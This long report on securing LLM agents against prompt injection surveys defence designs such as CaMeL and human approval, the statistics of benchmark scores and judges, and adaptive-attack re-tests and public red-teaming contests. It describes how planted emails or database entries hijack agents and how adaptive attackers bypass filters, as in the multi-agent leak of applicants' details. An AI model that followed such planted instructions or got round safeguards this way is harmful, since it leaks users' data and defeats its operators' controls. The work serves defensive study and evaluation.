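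Developers can also restrict what happens after a model reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that such text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. It offers six designs, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Design | In the email assistant | Remaining limit |
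|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot summarise mail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any mail | Planted text can still change the contents of a message it sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a yes or no, for example on whether it is an invoice | A malicious email can still pass as an invoice |
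| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads mail without tools | The planning model cannot react to what the mail contains |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the mail | Planted text can still change the contents of a message |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It addresses malicious text in the request, not in retrieved mail |

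Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the second, fourth and fifth designs suitable for an email and calendar assistant. They doubt that a fully general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

Another common safeguard is to have the AI system ask a person before doing anything risky. In Copilot for Outlook, the assistant can draft an email but the user has to send it. This breaks the attack chain if the user reads the draft carefully. But in Microsoft's 2026 tests, testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They wore users down with frequent requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In some systems the agent itself decided when to ask, and testers manipulated that decision.

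Microsoft now recommends that ordinary code decide when to ask for approval. The code should also base its description of the action on the actual tool call, because an agent under attack may write a misleading one. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) adds a check that ties each approval to one exact request, so an agent cannot get permission to email one person and then change the address. Neither measure helps much if a tired employee approves everything, so it makes sense to require approval only for a few actions that would be hard to undo.

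Microsoft and most other advisers recommend defence in depth because no single safeguard is reliable enough. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one attack in 1,000. But an attacker who can study each safeguard and find a way past it, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak, would get through more often. Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. A second classifier may miss the same well-written email as the first, while a block on outside addresses doesn't depend on how the email is worded.

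### CaMeL

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It combines several of these ideas and is built on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool a model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the models' work.

Suppose the director asks the assistant to send a contract to Priya, a supplier, at the address in Priya's last email. The privileged model receives this request but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, finds the contract and sends it. The interpreter runs the program and gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only an address. If the email contains an instruction to forward ten more messages, the assistant doesn't forward them, because the program has no such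 step and the privileged model never receives the instruction.

The attacker could still make the quarantined model return his own address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. If the company's policy allows only named people to receive contracts, the interpreter blocks the program's call to send one to an unknown address.

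This protection makes the assistant less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with the policies switched off. Their co-author Ilia Shumailov had helped design CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |

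GPT-5.5 completed six fewer tasks and Claude Fable 5 completed 24 fewer. Across five models, the average loss was 21.6 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a program before seeing the data. For example, if the director asks the assistant to do whatever Priya's email requires, the privileged model can't know which steps to write.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security separately, using a version of the test suite AgentDojo in which several agents work together. With CaMeL, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over the same five models. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL gave it no additional security in this test. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in a large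 public competition successfully attacked every frontier model included. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising new attacks.

CaMeL looks less useful with its policies switched on. When Ma and Schmid ran it on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, also reports that the policies blocked every attack but usefulness fell sharply, and that some injections got through without them. Both comparisons favour a competing design, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

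Some of this disagreement probably comes from the setup. CaMeL's privileged model needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. Policies also vary between companies. A buyer would therefore learn more from trying CaMeL on its own staff's tasks than from any of these percentages.

The design itself can fail when a user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, an agent told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely wrote a program that carried out whatever the file said, one instruction at a time, which gave the file's author control of the tools. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation also involved a user who had told the agent to follow a document. The other was a quirk of scoring, in which the test counted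 the agent's quotation of a hotel review as an attack.

The protection can also fail when several agents cooperate, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent handled it as untrusted data but then included it in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent wrote an extra step into its program and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. After the change, no attack in their test succeeded, and the share of maintenance tasks that the average model completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage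 points.

CaMeL moves much of the security work from the model to the interpreter, which can have ordinary bugs. Garby and colleagues found that it sometimes keeps a value labelled as trusted even when untrusted data helped determine it. A tester who wanted to break an assistant protected by CaMeL would therefore read the interpreter's code as well as write malicious emails.

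## What do benchmark scores measure?

Most of the security figures for CaMeL came from AgentDojo, a benchmark, or standard test that different teams can run on different systems. A benchmark produces a single figure, such as the 0.2% of attack attempts that succeeded with CaMeL in place. A company comparing two email assistants by such figures needs to know what each figure measures.

### The parts of a benchmark

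A security benchmark combines attack goals, a set of attacks, a target, a judge that decides whether each attack succeeded, and a metric that turns the judge's decisions into a score. The company could build one for its own assistant.

| Part | In a benchmark for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Attack goals | Forward a contract, or report a false account number |
| Attacks | Planted emails, either written in advance or generated for each assistant |
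| Target | One version of the assistant, with its usual tools and settings |
| Judge | A program that searches outgoing mail for the contract |
| Metric | The share of planted emails that caused a leak |

Changing any of these can change the score while the assistant stays the same. A fixed set of attacks gives every assistant the same test, but developers can prepare for it. Generated attacks are harder to prepare for, but their quality may differ from one assistant to another.

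RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, is the simplest of the three best-known benchmarks to judge, since a program only has to compare the model's label with the correct one. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume a white-box attacker who stays within the 8/255 bound for CIFAR-10 photographs. A program called AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of images the model still labels correctly at the end. Another attack might break more of them, so the true figure can be lower than the score but not higher.

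Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem before answering. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The best CIFAR-10 model on their March 2021 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. By 2026 the best model had reached 75.28%, the figure Bunzel reports, while the average across 98 models was 53.44%. All these scores measure robustness to one kind of small change to the input. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes new tests of ten leaderboard models that measured changes in several ways and exposed worst-case failures that a single measure hides.

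*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for whether language models refuse harmful requests. It has 510 attack goals, such as getting the model to write a program that secretly records keystrokes. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 include an image. The team tested 33 models and defences with 18 attack methods, from sending the request unaltered to GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to add to the request. They also fixed the length of the models' answers, because length alone could change the success rate per attempt by up to 30% with the judging methods of earlier papers.

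For most goals, HarmBench uses a language model that its team trained to judge whether an attempt succeeded. An attempt counts if the target clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a keystroke program that would not run still counts. This separates a model's safety training from its programming skill. At launch, no attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models in a family were no more robust than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to resist the GCG attack. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against it, compared with about 30% against the next most robust model. The training helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG.

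*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and reads data in which the attacker has planted an instruction. A program then checks the outcome, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting to make 629 cases.

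Benchmark scores measure how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes despite one, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first two figures are necessary because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. When the benchmark was released, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in under 25% of attempts on average, but the rate varied widely. Against GPT-4o, 92% of attempts in the Slack setting succeeded, but none made the agent both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details.

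Recent models resist the standard attack much better, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attempt in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), fewer than 10% of standard attempts succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without a defence, and none did once the researchers added a filter called PIGuard. Attacks generated for the target still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

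Two papers can report AgentDojo scores without having run the same test. The benchmark has grown since its original version. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1, and all the additions are in the office setting, which grew from 240 cases to 560. An agent that obeys the attacker in 92% of Slack cases and 10% of all others would obey in about 24% of attempts overall on the original version and 19% on the new one. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo results from only 130 cases.

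### Counting attempts or goals

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once. Suppose testers want the assistant to leak five contracts, they send it ten emails about each, and three of the 50 emails work. The rate per attempt is 6%. The rate per goal is 20% if all three emails leaked the same contract, and 60% if each leaked a different one.

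The rate per goal also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Both figures accurately describe the same assistant, so a vendor could advertise the 2% while a critic publishes the 64%.

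The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose the assistant leaks half the contracts with a 4% chance per attempt and never leaks the other half. The average chance is still 2%, but after 50 attempts on each contract the expected rate per goal is only about 44%. Repetition adds nothing if the model always chooses the likeliest next piece of text, as in the tests by Mazeika and colleagues, because the same request would then produce the same answer every time. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on later attempts, which would make 64% too low.

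*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers have confused the two rates. One team had reported that its jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. The team had collected 392 responses to each request for its own method and used the most harmful-looking one, but had collected a single response to each request for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. The paper compares this to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

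They then tested repetition by itself, sending 160 requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the best reached 88%. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that for some published jailbreaks, the number of tries matters more than the cleverness of the method. A paper that reports the best of 50 attempts should at least show the result of repeating the plain request 50 times.

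### What no successes can prove

Suppose that none of 100 planted emails works. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The result therefore rules out a true success rate above about 3% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% or 2% remains quite possible. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

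*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published benchmarks. A result of zero successes on AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, rules out failure rates above about 0.57%. That is good evidence against failures that happen once in 100 attempts. But a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 independent requests.

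Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails 0.5% of the time, a tester needs about 3,700 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By Kaur's calculation, a tester using the 400 text requests in HarmBench would detect it only 19% of the time.

Benchmark requests are also not fully independent, because writers produce many of them from the same template. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten requests per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. A hundred requests then give as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the 3% limit rises to between 5% and 6%. Kaur treats this as an approximation. By the same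 reasoning, an expert who writes 100 emails, each in response to the last reply, has completed only one trial.

Published reports are not always clear about what was counted. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%. But it collected five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic published. Users would want to know that rate because they receive individual responses.

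An attack success rate of zero can also result from an agent's hesitation to act. *Render Before Reading* describes trials in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt. The logs showed that the agent had often put off financial actions because it lacked details, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes another check, offered by AgentDojo, in which testers give the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, its failure to complete it for an attacker is little evidence of security.

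### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss successful attacks and flag failed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of successes that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it flags. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. The reported rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged attempts are false positives.

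A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation: (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) gives 2% again. But a small error in those rates can change the result substantially. If she believed the judge wrongly flagged 4% of failures instead of 5%, she would get 3.1%.

The same judge may also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured attack success rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

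*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) gives enough detail to see this happen in a real test. AVISE is an open-source framework for automated security testing from the University of Oulu in Finland. Its demonstration test uses 25 conversations based on Red Queen, a published jailbreak in which the user pretends to want to prevent a crime. In one, the user poses as a teacher worried that students are making a fake passport. A small language model can rewrite every message after the first to fit the target model's replies, and a model of the same type judges whether the final answer contains harmful instructions. The researchers ran the test on nine models, with and without the rewriting, and checked the judge's 450 decisions themselves.

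| | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the judge flagged | 60 of 225 (27%) | 113 of 225 (50%) |
| Successes by the researchers' count | 19 of 225 (8%) | 108 of 225 (48%) |
| Flagged attempts that the researchers confirmed | 16 of 60 | 101 of 113 |
| Judge's accuracy | 79% | 92% |

Rewriting almost doubled the success rate per attempt according to the judge, but increased it almost sixfold according to the researchers. For three of the nine models, the judge got the direction of the effect wrong. With Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, it flagged 13 conversations without rewriting and ten with it, while the researchers counted two and six. Lempinen and colleagues explain that they had designed the judge's instructions for conversations that followed the script, and conversations without rewriting tended to drift off it.

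The judge was 79% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would have been right about 92% of the time on the same conversations, because few attempts succeeded. Accuracy is a poor guide when successes are rare, so a report should give the two error rates separately.

The AVISE results also show that 25 attempts are too few to separate models with similar rates. With rewriting, the judge's rates ranged from 8% for Qwen 3.5 to 84% for Ministral 3 14B, clearly a real difference. But the 95% interval for Qwen 3.5 runs from 2% to 25%, and the interval for the model with the next-lowest rate, 12%, runs from 4% to 30%, so the results don't establish which of the two is safer. AVISE's printed reports suggest at least 100 runs.

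### Judges with different standards

Some disagreement between judges comes from different ideas of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG attack. Wan also labelled the responses by hand. Each model gave one response per harmful request, so the success rates per attempt and per goal are the same.

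| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's judge | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Wan's labels show hardly any difference, but HarmBench's judge makes Llama 3 look safer and OpenAI's tool makes it look more dangerous. HarmBench's judge missed 21 of the 48 successes that Wan had labelled, including many pieces of fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and it flagged some refusals apparently because they mentioned bombs. After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI's tool showed a statistically significant difference.

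Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one person's labels are a limited standard, and another annotator might have judged harm differently. In a review of 76 red-teaming papers, they found that only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge. The cutoff for success can also matter. On a scale of 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

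A program that checks what an agent did avoids much of this, but testers still have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* reports results under a strict rule, which requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing details. *GreyZone* (2026) warns against treating an agent's cooperative reply as a success. In one case, an attack on a coding assistant counted only if the secret credential appeared in a reply that the attacker could see. For the email assistant, a draft addressed to a stranger is a warning sign, but a leak happens only when the assistant sends it.

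### Contamination, saturation and real harm

Contamination means that a model has learned from the test, perhaps because its developer collected training data from websites where the test appeared. Such a model might refuse every request on the list but comply with a paraphrase. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of HarmBench's requests for final testing and forbid developers to tune on them or on anything equivalent in meaning. Because the list is public, compliance with this rule depends largely on trust, so Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some tests private. A defence can similarly overfit to an attack, which is one reason RobustBench's maintainers invite outsiders to attack its models with methods other than AutoAttack.

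A benchmark is saturated when most good systems score nearly perfectly, so it no longer distinguishes between them. AgentDojo's standard attack is nearly saturated for the strongest models. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites research in which a simple filter reduced attack success to zero on four public agent benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening, which is much more plausible than the filter having solved prompt injection.

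Some tests don't measure harm properly because they include requests that are harmless to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' policies. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The original study had reported success rates above 80% per goal in that category and treated them as a failure to enforce the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading because there is nothing wrong with a model answering a harmless question.

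Harmful information may also be easy to find elsewhere, as Sinha and colleagues pointed out about jailbreaks. One of HarmBench's creators searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several sets. The searches succeeded for half of the AdvBench sample, but for none of the HarmBench requests that came with specific background text. A high score on requests with such text is better evidence of danger, because the model provided something that a search engine did not.

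Kaur compared benchmark requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is a reason not to read a benchmark score as the failure rate customers will see. It does not show that the benchmark requests differ from real attacks, because the messages came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

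Average scores also don't reflect severity. AgentDojo's attack goals range from sending a generic email to revealing a security code, and each counts equally. An assistant that sent a hundred generic emails would score worse than one that leaked ten security codes. A company should therefore look at the results for the goals it fears most before the total.

### What benchmarks do well

These criticisms are mostly about reading too much into a score. Kaur argues that benchmarks are informative about common failures, and the arithmetic supports this. If a model failed on average once in 100 attempts, and the requests were independent, it would have only a 0.5% chance of completing AdvBench's 520 requests without a failure.

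Large differences between attacks can also persist when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues tested a second attack, which alters the model's internals to suppress refusals, and it scored far higher than GCG under all eight judges. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge.

Vendors can run benchmarks often because the tests need few resources. Lempinen and colleagues needed two graphics processors and a small language model to run their test, whereas skilled testers are scarce and take days. A vendor could run an automated test after every update and save its human testers for what the test can't cover.

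Benchmarks are especially good at catching regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Suppose the vendor updates the assistant's model, and 12 of 300 planted emails that failed last week now succeed. The vendor knows it should investigate before release, even if the emails don't represent what strangers really send. A new red-team exercise would be worse at this, because testers might find more leaks than last time if either the assistant or the testers had changed. If all 300 emails still fail, the vendor knows only that the update has not brought back those particular leaks.

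According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red-teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour doesn't need a score, because one leaked contract proves that a leak is possible, however rarely it happens.

### What a report should record

Wan, Chouldechova, Kaur and their colleagues recommend overlapping lists of things to report. For a test of the email assistant, the combined list is roughly as follows.

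| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model and goals | A stranger who can send mail but not log in tries to obtain any of 20 contracts |
| Target | Model version, standing instructions, tools, safeguards and randomness setting |
| Attacks | 15 emails per contract, fixed in advance and based on five templates |
| Definition of success | Contract text reaches an outside address, and unsent drafts don't count |
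| Results per attempt | 6 of 300 emails (2%) |
| Results per goal | 4 of 20 contracts after 15 attempts each (20%) |
| Uncertainty | Between 0.9% and 4.3% per attempt if the emails were independent, with a wider range to allow for shared templates |
| Judge | A program, with its misses and false alarms on a sample that a person checked |
| Ordinary use | The share of normal tasks completed with and without the safeguards |
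| Control | The success rate of the same emails against an assistant known to be vulnerable |

Companies rarely publish the control, according to Kaur, although many already have a suitable model to test. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the attack failed because the assistant was secure or because the emails were bad.

The example uses a single run. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, so a report should also give the number of runs and how much their results varied.

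Keeping a log of every attempt's result, as well as the totals, helps because a reader who disagrees with the definition of success can apply another one. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the records of earlier ones were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. The log may also contain emails that still work against the assistant, so the owner may prefer to show it to an auditor before anyone publishes it.

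## Do defences hold when the attacker adapts?

The testers in that example wrote all 300 emails before they began. An attacker who wants the contracts has no reason to limit himself to a fixed list. He can buy his own copy of the assistant, read what the vendor has published about its safeguards, and reword his email until it works. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Many defences that stop almost every attack on a fixed list fail against adaptive attacks.

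### Why fixed tests flatter defences

Suppose the vendor adds a filter for planted instructions. Let s(a, d) be 1 if attack a succeeds against defence d, and 0 if it fails. A test with a fixed list of N attacks measures the average

(1/N) × [s(a₁, d) + s(a₂, d) + … + s(a_N, d)]

An attacker needs only one success, so he cares about

max over a ∈ A of s(a, d)

where A contains every attack he can afford to try. The average can be 0 while the maximum is 1. Sending more emails of the same kind doesn't close the gap, because the attacker will look for one that is unlike them.

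The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the defence is built. Developers usually build a defence after studying known attacks, and often test it on attacks from the same collections. A filter trained on last year's attacks can score perfectly on them because it has learned their typical wording, which an attacker can avoid.

Researchers had already seen defences for image classifiers fail against adaptive attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-tested published defences and broke most of them. Many of the defences in the 2018 study had relied on uninformative gradients. Looking back on this work, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences.

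### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think the field forgot this lesson when it turned to language models. They re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, while the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. On HarmBench, the new attacks reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

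For the defences tested on AgentDojo, the attacker was a program built around another language model. It generated a text, received the agent's response and revised the text, up to 800 times per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, so these are rates per goal. The researchers used 80 scenarios, or slightly fewer for Protect AI.

| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
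|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detects attacks | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Detects attacks | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
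| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Without any defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, so a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score on the fixed test with that model. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%.

The fixed attack was a single template and the program had up to 800 tries, so some of the gap may come from repetition. But the successful searches were fairly short, with the median number of queries before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 across the combinations in the table. Telling the program about the defence also helped. Against MELON on a Llama model, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios without this information and in 95% with a full description.

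Other re-tests also found that defences weaken when the attacker adapts, but the size of the effect varied. An earlier one, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites, bypassed all eight defences it examined, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The success rates above 90% therefore apply to particular models and a well-equipped attacker, and shouldn't be generalised.

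Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is better at protecting a known password than a contract, which a model could paraphrase. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of the attacks they chose could not have succeeded against an agent that fixes its plan before reading outside text.

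### The Gray Swan competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a larger test in which they invited the public to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed on every type of behaviour targeted. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

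Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but wasn't proportionally harder to attack. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

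*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up devoted to planted text. This time an attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

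Capability was again only weakly linked to attack success. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Within the Claude family, bigger models were safer, and the rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku to 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability. They also warn that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker often would not.

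### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports a new version in October with $300,000 in prizes.

Success rates for a single attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra, both listed in November. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong planted instructions of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so some scenarios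 are probably much harder to break than others.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the recent Claude models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 almost entirely resisted fixed disguises for harmful requests. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and describes an automated attacker, a model trained to find new weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, while planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so a low failure rate against it is weaker evidence than the same rate against an attacker the developers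 had never used.

In November, Google DeepMind published a test with a stronger attacker, made up of 16 cooperating agents that shared a limit of 320 attempts per scenario (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target perform one exact action unrelated to the user's request. The action was often harmless, so the test measured whether a model would follow a stranger's instructions, separately from whether it would refuse to do harm. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 attempts.

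| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% |

With all 320 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked a copy of itself in 34% of scenarios. A company that had tested the model only against the weaker attacker would have recorded no successful attacks.

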